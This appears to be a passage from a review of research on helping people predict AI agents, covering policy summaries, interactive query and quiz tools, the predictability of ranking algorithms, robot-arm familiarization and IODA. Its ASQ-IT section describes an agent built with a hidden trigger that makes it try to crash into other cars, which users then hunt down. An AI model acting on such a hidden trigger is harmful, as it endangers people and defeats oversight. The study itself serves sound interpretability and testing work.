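Participants in the robot-arm experiment and in Huang and colleagues' driving experiment had to pick out the agent's behaviour from a few options, which is easier than predicting it. Someone who knows only that the arm doesn't move naturally can get half the answers right by elimination, but she couldn't say where its elbow will be in two seconds, which she needs to know if she is standing next to it. Horter, Booth and Gadiraju describe identification as an intermediate step towards testing prediction.

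Lage and colleagues' participants also chose from a list, but it contained every possible action, so they couldn't use the options to narrow down the answer. They were right less than half the time on average, even though they predicted only one action at a time. The tasks are too different to attribute their lower accuracy to the type of question alone.

Newer methods have not closed this gap. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) converts 50 runs into text and has a language model summarize them. A summary might mention that the agent turns towards the nearest key or door. People preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and identified agents at least as well with them. A written summary saves viewers from finding the pattern themselves, but it comes from the same kind of recorded runs, so it provides no better evidence about untested conditions. Identifying agents also again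 tests recognition.

Amir and Amir suggested in 2018 that researchers should also judge summaries by how well people predict an agent's actions. For a robot arm, researchers could ask people to draw its path before showing them any videos to choose from. That would show whether people who pick the right video knew how the arm would move or had only ruled out the other videos.

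## Letting people question and test the policy

Someone who watches a policy summary sees only the situations that an algorithm or a researcher chose for her. If she wonders what the agent would do in a different situation, she has to guess. Interactive tools let her investigate. Researchers have tested four kinds of interaction, which would look like this in the four-room grid:

- **Setting up a situation:** she puts the agent in the top-right room, moves the marker and watches what happens.
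- **Searching past behaviour:** she asks for recorded runs in which the agent stopped on a square without the marker.
- **Answering quizzes:** a program shows her the agent in some square and asks where it will go next.
- **Editing an input:** she takes a situation in which she knows the agent's choice, changes one detail and checks whether the choice changes.

When a person sets up a situation or edits an input, the policy makes a new decision, so she may learn something that isn't in any recording. Searching recordings only helps her find what is already in them. A quiz that doesn't reveal the right answers gives her no new information about the policy, but it may make her notice what she doesn't know, and it gives a teacher or a program information about what she believes.

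### Designing one's own examples

Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, compared examples chosen by software with examples that people designed themselves. (They ran their trial with a physical sorting robot later.) Their system, AI Teacher, taught 24 participants about three simulated robots:

- A rescue robot put out a fire, cleared debris, picked up a patient and visited a hospital, in that order, while avoiding a pond.
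- A navigation robot went to the nearest odd-numbered door and avoided the even-numbered ones.
- A recycling robot picked items off a moving conveyor belt, preferring some kinds of item to others.

Participants could see 25 examples per robot, each consisting of a state and the robot's action in it. For one robot, Huang and colleagues' algorithm chose the examples. For another, participants designed every example themselves by changing the state and asking what the robot would do. For the third, they combined the two methods in whatever proportion they liked. The researchers varied which method went with which robot. Participants then predicted the robot's next action in 20 states. The researchers had picked half of these states at random and half by hand.

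The average score was 75%. With the recycling robot, people who used the mixture scored 90%, compared with 68% for people who saw only chosen examples. That gap was particularly large, so it probably overstates the usual benefit. The mixture also beat chosen examples with the other two robots, and did about as well as self-designed examples alone. But the overall effect of the teaching method on people's predictions was not significant (p = 0.17). Only eight people learned about each robot by each method, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

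Some of the benefit of letting participants design their own examples may come from variety. Examples chosen by an algorithm came in runs of five consecutive moves, so 25 of them showed only five stretches of behaviour, while participants who designed their own could use 25 unrelated states. The mixture's chosen examples also came from a newer algorithm, but this can't be the main reason the mixture did well, since people who used no algorithm did about as well.

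Ninety-two percent of participants rated designing their own cases as important for their learning, compared with 63% for the quizzes that AI Teacher also gave them. Three-quarters wanted both examples chosen for them and examples they designed, in proportions they could set themselves. The quizzes didn't reveal the right answers, but participants could check an answer by setting up the same state. One participant wrote that the quizzes suggested new cases, which they could then test by designing examples.

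Qian and Unhelkar define a user's knowledge of a robot as her simulatability score over every state in the task. The robots' policies covered all of these states, so the test states could be new to the participants but were not out-of-distribution for the robots. The score doesn't include situations outside the task, such as a cat on the conveyor belt.

The number of states didn't determine how hard a robot was to learn. Many participants found the navigation robot the hardest, though it had only 400 states and the recycling robot had about 80,000. The researchers think this is because the navigation robot did things people didn't expect, such as driving backwards.

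### Searching recorded behaviour

To set up a situation, a user needs a robot or simulator that she can control. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a tool that needs only recordings. It works in three steps:

1. The software records many runs and labels each frame with simple facts, such as "lane 1" or "behind a car", using rules written by an expert.
2. The user chooses from menus how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between.
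3. The software turns her choices into a logical formula, finds the clips that satisfy it and shows her up to four at a time.

For example, suppose an agent drives on a four-lane highway, and she wants to see it start in lane 1 behind a car, get clear of the car at some point and finish in lane 4. The formula is

$$(\varphi_s\wedge\varphi_c)\wedge F\,\neg\varphi_c\wedge FG\,\varphi_e$$

where $\varphi_s$ is the start ("lane 1"), $\varphi_c$ is the condition that changes ("behind a car") and $\varphi_e$ is the end ("lane 4"). $F$ means "in some frame", and $FG$ means "from some frame until the end of the clip". She never sees the formula, and the menus allow 30,000 different queries.

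Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without training in logic could use the tool. They asked 40 online participants to match queries with clips and written descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing positions such as "behind" and "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

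They then tested whether ASQ-IT helped people find a fault. They built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of this, suggested what might trigger the change and then investigated, eight using ASQ-IT and five watching a fixed series of 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. A final answer earned 3 points for the exact trigger, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for an unrelated one.

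| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS clips |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before investigating | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Average score after investigating | 1.88 | 1.40 |
| People who ended with the exact trigger | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Clips watched, on average | 30 | 47 |

The groups are too small for a statistical test. The scoring also exaggerates the HIGHLIGHTS group's decline. At first, people could list several triggers and earn 2 points if the exact one was among them, but at the end they had to choose just one.

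How people investigated is more informative than the scores. One ASQ-IT user thought the trigger was being above a car, either in lane 2 only or in any lane. They searched for clips of the agent above a car in lane 2 and saw it start to lose control, then looked for clips of it above a car in other lanes. People with fixed clips had to wait for a useful one. One complained that "watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence". Three of the five dropped the exact trigger in favor of a more general answer that was only partly right.

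Six of the eight ASQ-IT users adjusted their confidence to fit what they had found, and four of those six became less confident. A seventh user became more confident in an answer that was only partly correct.

In these results, the fault appeared in the recordings. If an agent misbehaves only in fog and all the recordings are from clear days, no query will find the problem. An empty result is also ambiguous, because the agent may avoid the behaviour or may never have had the chance to show it.

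A query can also hide failures. One participant asked for clips that ended in lane 1 to see whether the agent would cope or crash. The experimenter had to explain that the tool returns only clips in which the agent reached that lane. A user who wants to know how often the agent fails would need to specify the start and leave the end blank. Amitai and colleagues contrast their tool with a method by Rupprecht and colleagues that generates new situations to expose an agent's weaknesses. That method can go beyond the recordings, but it isn't designed to let users ask their own questions.

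### Quizzes that reveal what a person believes

Software could choose better examples for someone if it knew what she already believed. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, developed Personalized Policy Summarization, which uses quizzes to find out. The program has a list of candidate policies that the user might have in mind and estimates how strongly she believes in each. It assumes that she answers a quiz according to one of them, $h$, and asks about the state $s$ in which her answer $a$ should leave the least uncertainty about which one it is:

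$$s_q=\arg\min_{s}\,H(h\mid a;s)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals zero when only one candidate remains.

Suppose a user of the four-room grid is equally likely to believe that the policy heads for the marker, heads for the corner or follows a memorised route. The entropy over these three possible beliefs is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Asking her to predict the first move of a training run would not reduce it, since she would give the same answer whichever she believed.

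In a better question, the agent starts in the middle of the top-right room, in line with the doors to its left and below it, and the marker is moved to the top-left room. Someone who thinks the agent goes to the marker would answer "left", and someone who thinks it goes to the corner would answer "down". Someone who believes in the memorised route expects random moves here, so she might give any of the four answers. The question would reduce the entropy to 0.60 bits on average. If she answers "left", there is an 80% chance that she believes the agent goes to the marker.

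The program then chooses examples using a Bayesian learner model like the one behind Huang and colleagues' driving examples, but it allows for the possibility that she misunderstands an example $e$:

$$b'(\pi)=p_c\,P(\pi\mid e)+(1-p_c)\,b(\pi)$$

Here $b(\pi)$ is her estimated belief in policy $\pi$ before the example, $b'(\pi)$ is her estimated belief afterwards, and $p_c$ is the probability that she understands the example. The program starts with $p_c = 0.5$ and later sets it to the share of quiz questions she has answered correctly. Suppose an example would raise her belief in the true policy from 1/3 to 1 if she fully understood it. With $p_c = 0.5$, the program raises its estimate only to 2/3, so it may show her another example of the same thing.

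Qian and colleagues tested the program on 30 students, using versions of the navigation and rescue robots. Everyone saw the same six examples of a robot's original behaviour and then learned that a software update might have changed it. They saw three examples of the new behaviour, answered six quiz questions and saw three more examples. The program used quiz answers to choose examples for half the students, while the rest saw examples that didn't depend on their answers. At the end, everyone ranked the robot's goals by priority.

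| Robot | Generic examples | Personalised examples |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 71% | 86% |
| Rescue | 77% | 88% |

The researchers describe this improvement as significant. Students with personalised examples also did better on questions about what the robot would do next and what they should do when working with it.

Both groups answered quizzes, so the trial shows the effect of personalising the examples but not the effect of quizzing people. The updated robots moved around the same grids as before, so the trial tested a change in the policy rather than in the conditions. This is more like the case of the doctor who keeps trusting an updated system on the wrong patients than the case of an operator whose robot enters an unfamiliar building.

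In a separate online study, Qian and colleagues tested whether people could predict a robot's actions from a verbal description of its goal. They told 33 people each robot's goal, for instance that it would go to the closest door but avoid door 4, and then asked 12 questions about each robot's next action. People answered an average of 5.97 correctly for the navigation robot and 9.09 for the rescue robot, compared with the 2.4 expected from guessing among the five actions. The researchers concluded that a verbal description was not enough.

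One likely reason is that a goal doesn't determine every move. If the navigation robot had to drive forward and turn, it always drove forward first, and nobody could have worked that out from its goal. The researchers also suspect that some online participants weren't paying attention. No participants learned from demonstrations instead, so the study doesn't show that demonstrations would have worked better.

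The study also showed how hard it is to infer beliefs from a few answers. The program identified the exact policy a person had read about for 12 of the 33 people with the rescue robot, but for only 2 of the 33 with the navigation robot. In many other cases, it chose a policy that took the same action as the correct one in about 96% of states.

### Editing inputs and still predicting badly

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people far more opportunity to test a model, but participants still predicted its output badly. The 173 online participants worked with classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each of 30 reviews, they first guessed the model's output. They then saw the output and had up to three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident, without changing what the review said about the hotel. The model's confidence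 updated as they edited. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so the average participant saw the model respond to about 225 texts.

On 20 of the reviews, most groups also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that mattered most. The other ten, mixed in among them, had no explanations and served as the test. The table shows the results for BERT, the more complex of the two models. Integrated gradients is another way to score words by their influence.

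| Explanation | Correct predictions, all reviews | Outputs changed by editing, test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simple model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Word weights and a list of cue words | 55.7% | **31.6%** |

People were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and no explanation significantly improved their predictions. With the other model, which adds up a weight for each word, accuracy was lower, at 53% to 55%.

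Every group could edit, so these figures don't show whether editing improved people's predictions. The averages also include guesses from the start of the session, before participants had learned anything about the model.

Information about BERT's general tendencies did help people change its output. Arora and colleagues trained a simple model to copy BERT's outputs by giving each word a fixed weight. One group saw these weights as highlighting, along with the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each answer. On the test reviews, without this help, they changed BERT's output 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for people who had never seen an explanation. No other group in the table did significantly better than those people.

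Changing an output is easier than predicting one. Someone who has learned that "my family" makes a review look fake to the model can delete the phrase to lower the model's confidence that the review is fake. To predict the output, she has to judge whether those words outweigh everything else in the review. Arora and colleagues similarly say that people may learn a few associations without understanding how the model combines them.

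Asking questions worked better in a study with simpler input. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) used a model that predicted from a few facts about a person whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. One group chose questions from a menu, such as which facts mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed. The other group got all the answers in a written report. Both groups predicted the model's output for each person before seeing it.

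In a final test, the people who had chosen their own questions predicted the model's behavior significantly better (p = 0.004) but were not significantly more confident. The researchers excluded people who didn't finish, rushed or failed attention checks, which left 107 of the 200 recruited, so less careful users might benefit less.

The people who improved most had asked more often what would happen if a fact changed. But both they and the people who improved least rated this kind of question as the least useful.

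The final test covered the same people as the initial test, so it doesn't show how well participants would have predicted less familiar cases. A pilot with 80 students suggests those would have been harder to predict. When the practice questions were about randomly chosen cases, students struggled to apply what they had just learned. Mindlin and colleagues therefore switched to questions about slightly altered versions of the person participants had just studied.

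*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) included unfamiliar cases. In two of its three tasks, participants judged whether defendants would break the law again. They could change facts about a defendant and see how an AI's prediction changed. Some defendants came from groups missing from the AI's training data, such as younger people when the AI had learned only from older ones.

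People who could edit the facts didn't reliably make better decisions about familiar or unfamiliar defendants, but they were more likely to call the AI's help useful. They were also more likely to name characteristics such as age and race as important, and less likely to identify the features that mattered most in the data. The researchers suggest that interaction may reinforce people's existing biases. They measured people's decisions rather than their predictions of the AI, so people may have become better at predicting it without making better decisions.

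### When interaction should help in new conditions

Interaction seems most likely to help people predict behavior in unfamiliar situations if they can create such a situation, commit to a prediction and then see the result. For example, a user who believes that the grid agent looks for the marker could move the marker, write down that the agent will follow it, and then watch the agent walk to the empty corner instead.

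If she could only search training runs, she would never see the marker anywhere else. If she watched without predicting first, she might persuade herself that she had expected the corner. If she predicted but never saw the result, she would have no reason to change her mind. Researchers have tested only parts of this argument.

| Step | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Create the situation | People learned about as well from self-designed examples as from a mixture, in ordinary conditions | Creating out-of-distribution situations improves predictions about others like them |
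| Commit to a prediction | Not separately | Predicting first makes a surprising result more instructive |
| See the result | People using a loan-risk AI rated their understanding lower after seeing how badly they had predicted it | Seeing results makes later predictions more accurate |
| All three together, in new conditions | Not against a group without them | The combination works better than watching chosen examples |

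Frost and colleagues' videos from new starting positions add some support for the first step, but the viewers only watched them. Everyone in the later sorting-robot trial could set up their own scenes, so the trial doesn't show how much being able to do so helped.

Researchers could test whether creating the situations helps people predict the policy by pairing each person who designs tests with someone who only watches the same runs. If both predict equally well afterwards, the benefit comes from seeing the runs, and a developer could show everyone the most informative ones. Half of each group could also write down a prediction before every run, to measure the effect of predicting first.

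Users will also test only what they think of. Someone who is sure that the CoinRun agent goes wherever the coin is has no reason to move the coin. Software could suggest situations in which plausible policies would behave differently, then run the real policy after the user has predicted what it will do. Personalized Policy Summarization already chooses its quiz questions by looking for such situations. None of these experiments tested the two steps together, and the method would still depend on someone having included the true policy, or one like it, among the candidates.

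Even a well-chosen test shows what the policy does in only one situation, so the user still has to work out what it will do in others. After a few tests of a robot that sorts blocks by size and colour, a user may know its whole rule. But participants who saw BERT respond to about 225 texts could still hardly predict its output for the next review. People can therefore probably learn more from testing a policy if it follows a rule simple enough to discover in a few tries.

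## Making the policy itself easier to predict

Demonstrations, explanations and quizzes try to improve the observer's mental model and leave the policy unchanged. A developer can also change the policy so that people have less to learn. The obvious change is to simplify it, and workers on the simulated assembly line did better when the AI's error boundary was simple and its updates introduced no new mistakes. But a simpler policy may be worse at its job. *ReShap* (2026) describes a test in which people see a readable version of an Atari game agent's policy and work out by hand what the agent will do. Even if people can do this, a developer who uses the readable version may lose some of the agent's skill, while one who keeps the original network can rely on people's predictions only where the two versions agree.

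### Three conditions for predicting an algorithm

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* that a policy can be extremely complicated inside and still be easy to predict. They studied algorithms that rank social media posts. Such an algorithm is a policy whose state is a collection of posts and whose action is a ranking.

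Their theory starts from three things a person does to build a mental model. She notices what the algorithm responds to, combines what she has noticed into one idea, and applies that idea to new cases. Each step can fail, so the theory has three conditions:

$$\text{predictable}\iff\text{available}\wedge\text{compact}\wedge\text{aligned}$$

Each algorithm in the last column of the table fails one condition and meets the other two.

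| Condition | Meaning | Algorithm that meets it | Algorithm that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | The concept comes readily to mind | Most likes first | Most commas first, as a share of all punctuation |
| Compact | The behaviour forms a single idea | Best writing first | Best or worst writing first, depending on whether a post has more likes than the median |
| Aligned | The person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way | Newest first | Most caring first, as judged by a model that isn't accurate enough on political posts |

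"Aligned" has a narrower meaning here than in AI safety, where it usually concerns human values. An algorithm that ranks posts by how insulting they are is aligned in this sense if its ranking matches the user's judgment of which posts are insulting.

Whether an algorithm meets the conditions depends on who is predicting it and what information they can see. Software that distinguishes crows from ravens may be easy for a birdwatcher to predict and hard for anyone else. Ranking by likes would be much less available if the website didn't display the number of likes.

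### Predicting the order of political posts

Popowski and colleagues recruited 1,250 people online in the United States and assigned each person one of 25 algorithms, with about 50 people per algorithm. Participants first studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X for at least a minute, without being told how the algorithm worked. They then answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it. Each question showed two posts and asked which the algorithm would rank higher.

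People's predictions were correct 85% of the time on average for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the other 20, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was 79.6% on the hardest of the five and 61.6% on the easiest of the other 20.

The researchers also estimated how much each condition contributed alone and in combination. If $a$, $c$ and $l$ equal 1 when an algorithm is available, compact and aligned, and 0 otherwise, then the probability $p$ of a correct prediction follows

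$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\cdots+1.826\,(a\,c\,l)$$

where the dots stand for the effects of single conditions and pairs. None of those was statistically significant, but the effect of having all three was. With all three conditions met, the estimates imply that a typical participant would be right about 57% of the time without the last term and 89% with it.

The amount of computation behind an algorithm was a poor guide to how well people predicted it:

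| | People predicted it well | People did little better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count | Most likes, newest | Most commas, most first-person pronouns |
| Neural network | Severe toxicity, writing quality | Relevance to winter |

An algorithm's computational complexity is different from its cognitive complexity, which is how hard it is for a person to represent. GPT-4o rated the writing quality of each post using calculations nobody could follow, but participants could judge writing for themselves and usually agreed with its ratings. Counting commas takes one line of code, but few people thought of commas.

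Part of the result is true almost by definition. The researchers made some algorithms unaligned by swapping posts at random, and no mental model can predict a random swap. They also decided which algorithms met which conditions. They registered their hypothesis in advance, but a critic could still say that any concept people fail to notice was therefore never available. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure the conditions separately, for instance by asking people to list plausible algorithms before the test. Popowski and colleagues suggest such a measure for future work.

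### Right answers from the wrong rule

Some participants were exceptions to the "if and only if" claim. About 8% scored at least 80% even though their description of the algorithm had little or nothing to do with the real one. One woman, whose feed used a complicated ratio of likes, retweets and views, put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time. Two people whose feed counted first-person pronouns ranked posts lower if the posts were 15 to 17 days old, and were almost always right.

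Many people who saw one of the five predictable algorithms still had the wrong rule. Only 133 of all 1,250 participants described their algorithm correctly or nearly so. Of these, 125 had seen one of those five, which is about half of everyone who did. Many of the other half must also have predicted well, because average accuracy was 85%.

They could do this because different rules often gave the same answer. Every question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. On these pairs, ranking by views gave the same order as ranking by likes 100% of the time, and putting the less toxic post first gave the same order as ranking by writing quality 85% of the time. The theory therefore describes average accuracy better than it describes individuals. For a given set of posts, someone can predict an algorithm that fails one or more of the three conditions, or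 can predict an algorithm that meets all three even if they don't know what it does.

This matters a lot under distribution shift. The test posts were new to the participants, but they came from the same collection as the practice posts, so the same coincidences held. Someone who thinks the feed ranks by views is relying on a coincidence, as the CoinRun agent did, and will be wrong once the feed includes a post that many people saw but few liked.

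Popowski and colleagues have some direct evidence of this. In an earlier version of their experiment, people predicted a feed ranked by likes divided by views better than the theory allowed, and many were using unrelated rules. They then ran another study with posts chosen to remove coincidental matches between those rules and the feed, and accuracy fell. Partly because it was unclear whether a ratio of two numbers counts as compact, they left this algorithm out of the final experiment, which made that test cleaner but less demanding.

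A change of setting can also affect whether an algorithm meets these conditions. A toxicity model that agrees with people about political posts may disagree with them about jokes between friends. If a policy's behaviour is ambiguous, people tend to choose the rule that comes to mind most easily. Of the participants whose algorithm ignored likes, views and similar numbers, 44% thought it used them. In the four-room grid, "goes to the marker" probably comes to mind more easily than "goes to the bottom-right corner", so an observer may settle on it even if it is wrong. A developer who wants people to predict the agent in new settings therefore has to make sure that the agent has learned the obvious rule, for example by moving the marker during training.

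### Getting used to a robot's movements

For a robot arm, the most available expectation is often that it will move efficiently or as a person would. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), tested how far people could get used to an arm that did or didn't move in this way. Their robot, HERB, chose a path $\xi$ for its arm by minimising a cost that combined the distance its joints moved with a penalty for passing close to obstacles. The first part was

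$$\int \xi'(t)^{T}\,W\,\xi'(t)\,dt$$

where $\xi'(t)$ is the speed of each joint at time $t$ and $W$ sets how much each joint's movement costs. With equal weights, the arm moved fairly naturally. To make its movements less natural, the researchers raised the cost of moving the wrist and lowered the cost of moving the shoulder, the reverse of how people reach for things.

Online participants watched 13 videos of the arm reaching for a bottle in different places on a table. They took a test before and after watching. In the test, they saw the arm's starting position, spent a minute imagining how it would move, and described the movement. They then chose which of three videos matched what they had expected, or answered "none".

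| Movement | People | Before the 13 videos | After the 13 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| More natural | 25 | 62% | 77% |
| Less natural | 24 | 34% | 48% |

Both improvements were significant, but people predicted the natural movement better with no preparation than they predicted the unnatural one after watching all the videos. This suggests that changing the policy can help more than teaching people about it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the test of the unnatural movement often included the natural one as a wrong answer. In those cases, 48% of people still chose the natural movement after the videos, and 43% correctly chose the unnatural one.

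Dragan and Srinivasa showed other groups 21 or 29 videos of the unnatural movement, but these groups were no more accurate than the one that saw 13. The group that saw 29 was less accurate, even for situations that had appeared in the videos. The researchers suggest that people who saw more examples may have looked for a general rule and remembered individual cases less well, but caution that the drop could be due to chance.

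Familiarity also didn't improve predictions in every new situation. For the natural movement, accuracy rose when the bottle was in a familiar place but the arm started from a new position or had a new obstacle to avoid. It didn't rise for two bottle positions at the limits of the task, which the videos had left out. Participants were still confident they could predict the robot, with an average rating of 5.76 out of 7.

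In another experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they could while feeling sure that the arm wouldn't hit them. At first they stood about 33 inches away on average. After watching the videos, they stood 7.35 inches closer, and eight of the 16 were now too close to be safe.

After the videos, people stood about 26 inches away on average, close to the safe distance of about 25 inches for the natural movement and 28 for the unnatural one. But when people's estimates are centred on the edge of the danger zone, about half of them will be inside it. Before the videos, their uncertainty had given them a margin of safety. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable movement might sometimes be safer because it discourages people from trusting the robot too much. The evidence for this is thin, since five of eight people stood too close to the natural movement and three of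 eight to the unnatural one, a difference that could easily be chance. Marking a safe distance on the floor would also be simpler than making the robot move less predictably.

A developer could also find out what movements people expect and have the robot make them. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes collecting the movements that people would choose or approve for a task and using these to estimate what people would find predictable. It also calls for robots to recover from problems in predictable ways. That would be particularly useful in new conditions, where a robot is more likely to need to recover and people are less likely to have seen it do so.

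### Acting as if in a familiar state

Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues, in *Imagining In-distribution States* (2024), went further and changed what a robot does when it reaches a state its user hasn't seen. In their example, Sally owns a robot arm that carries cups of tea without spilling. She wants to water her flowers by having it carry a cup of water across the flower bed while she turns its wrist to pour. The robot's training penalised spills, so it never learned to keep going with a tilted cup and may move erratically. Sally expects it to keep going because she has seen only successful deliveries.

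The researchers' method, IODA (Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions), compares the robot's state $s$ with a set $D$ of states from earlier runs. If $s$ is too different from all of them, the robot acts as if it were in the nearest one:

$$a=\pi(s'),\qquad s'=\arg\min_{z\in D} d(s,z)$$

Here $d$ adds up the differences between two states. When Sally tilts the cup, the nearest familiar state has the cup upright at about the same point on the path. The unchanged policy receives that state instead of the real one, so the arm continues across the flower bed.

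IODA assumes that people expect a robot in a new state to do what it did in the most similar state they have seen. Most people in the simulated drug-treatment task described making their predictions in a similar way, but the assumption won't hold for someone who reasons from the robot's goal. People's judgments about which states are similar may also differ from the formula's output.

Eighteen people tried to pour beads from a moving cup evenly into five containers. The error was the total shortfall from 68 grams in each container, so filling three containers exactly and putting 40 and 30 grams in the others would give an error of 66 grams. Everyone first watched the robot carry the cup to three places, then did the task once with each of three versions, in varying order:

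- **Unaltered policy:** the arm tended to move away from the middle of the flower bed when the user tilted the cup. Five people worked out that they could wait until the cup was near the far end and pour as it came back.
- **Stopping:** the arm stopped whenever beads were spilling and continued when they weren't. Many people learned to use this after some trial and error.
- **IODA:** the arm kept moving along roughly its usual path.

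People said that IODA matched their expectations best and the unaltered policy worst. They also poured most evenly with IODA. Its advantage was very large over the unaltered policy and smaller over stopping (p = 0.020), but people also finished much faster with IODA.

Across the three versions, people who said the robot had behaved as they expected also poured better. Sheidlower and colleagues take this as a sign that meeting expectations matters for this kind of shared control. But people gave these ratings after the task, so a good result may have made the robot seem more predictable. IODA also kept the arm over the containers, which would help even someone with no expectations. The study didn't ask people to predict the arm's movements, so it is stronger evidence that IODA helps people complete this task than that it makes a robot easier to predict.

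### When the expected action is the wrong one

IODA works by withholding information from the policy. In the flower-bed task, the missing information was that the cup was spilling, and Sally wanted it to spill. The same substitution could do harm in other situations, as these invented examples show:

| Why the state is unfamiliar | What IODA might do | Would it suit the situation? |
|---|---|---|
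| Sally tilts the cup over her flowers | Keep moving | Yes |
| Sally tilts the cup by accident over a laptop | Keep moving and spread the spill | No, stopping would be better |
| Someone has left a vase in the arm's path | Follow a path from a run without the vase | No, it might hit the vase |

In the last two cases, Sally could predict the robot's behavior perfectly and still be unhappy with it, or even be too late to stop it. The unaltered policy may not handle a vase any better if its training included no vases. The loss from using IODA is greatest when the unaltered policy would have handled the new situation well, and smallest when its response would have been close to random. A developer could reduce this loss by replacing only the part of the state that the user controls, such as the angle of the wrist, and keeping the real readings for obstacles and people, though the robot would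 still need a good response to them.

Developers of language models face a similar choice between fixed rules and judgment. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public description of how its models should behave, argues that explicit rules reduce variation across similar prompts. It adds that default behaviours let people anticipate what a model will do without writing detailed instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for Claude, agrees that clear rules are more predictable but notes that they often don't cover every situation. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgment, which it says adapts better to new situations "at some expense of predictability". It considers rules most useful where mistakes would be severe, where a model's judgment may not be robust, or where people could exploit the lack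 of a firm commitment.

In Popowski and colleagues' terms, a rule such as "never do X" is compact, and people will usually agree with the model about whether it applies. "Use good judgment" is also a single familiar idea, but people disagree about what it requires, so a model that follows it may not be aligned with any particular user's expectations. People are likely to disagree most in unusual cases, where a fixed rule is also most likely to give a bad result.

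Recent models have moved further towards judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the company's guidance around five values, on the grounds that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. This may well improve behaviour in new situations, but the five values help a user predict that behaviour less than a rule that covers her case would.

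Even a clear rule helps people predict a model's behaviour only if the model has learned it. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A user who relies on the published rule could then predict wrongly, as would someone who expected the CoinRun agent to collect the coin because it was supposed to.
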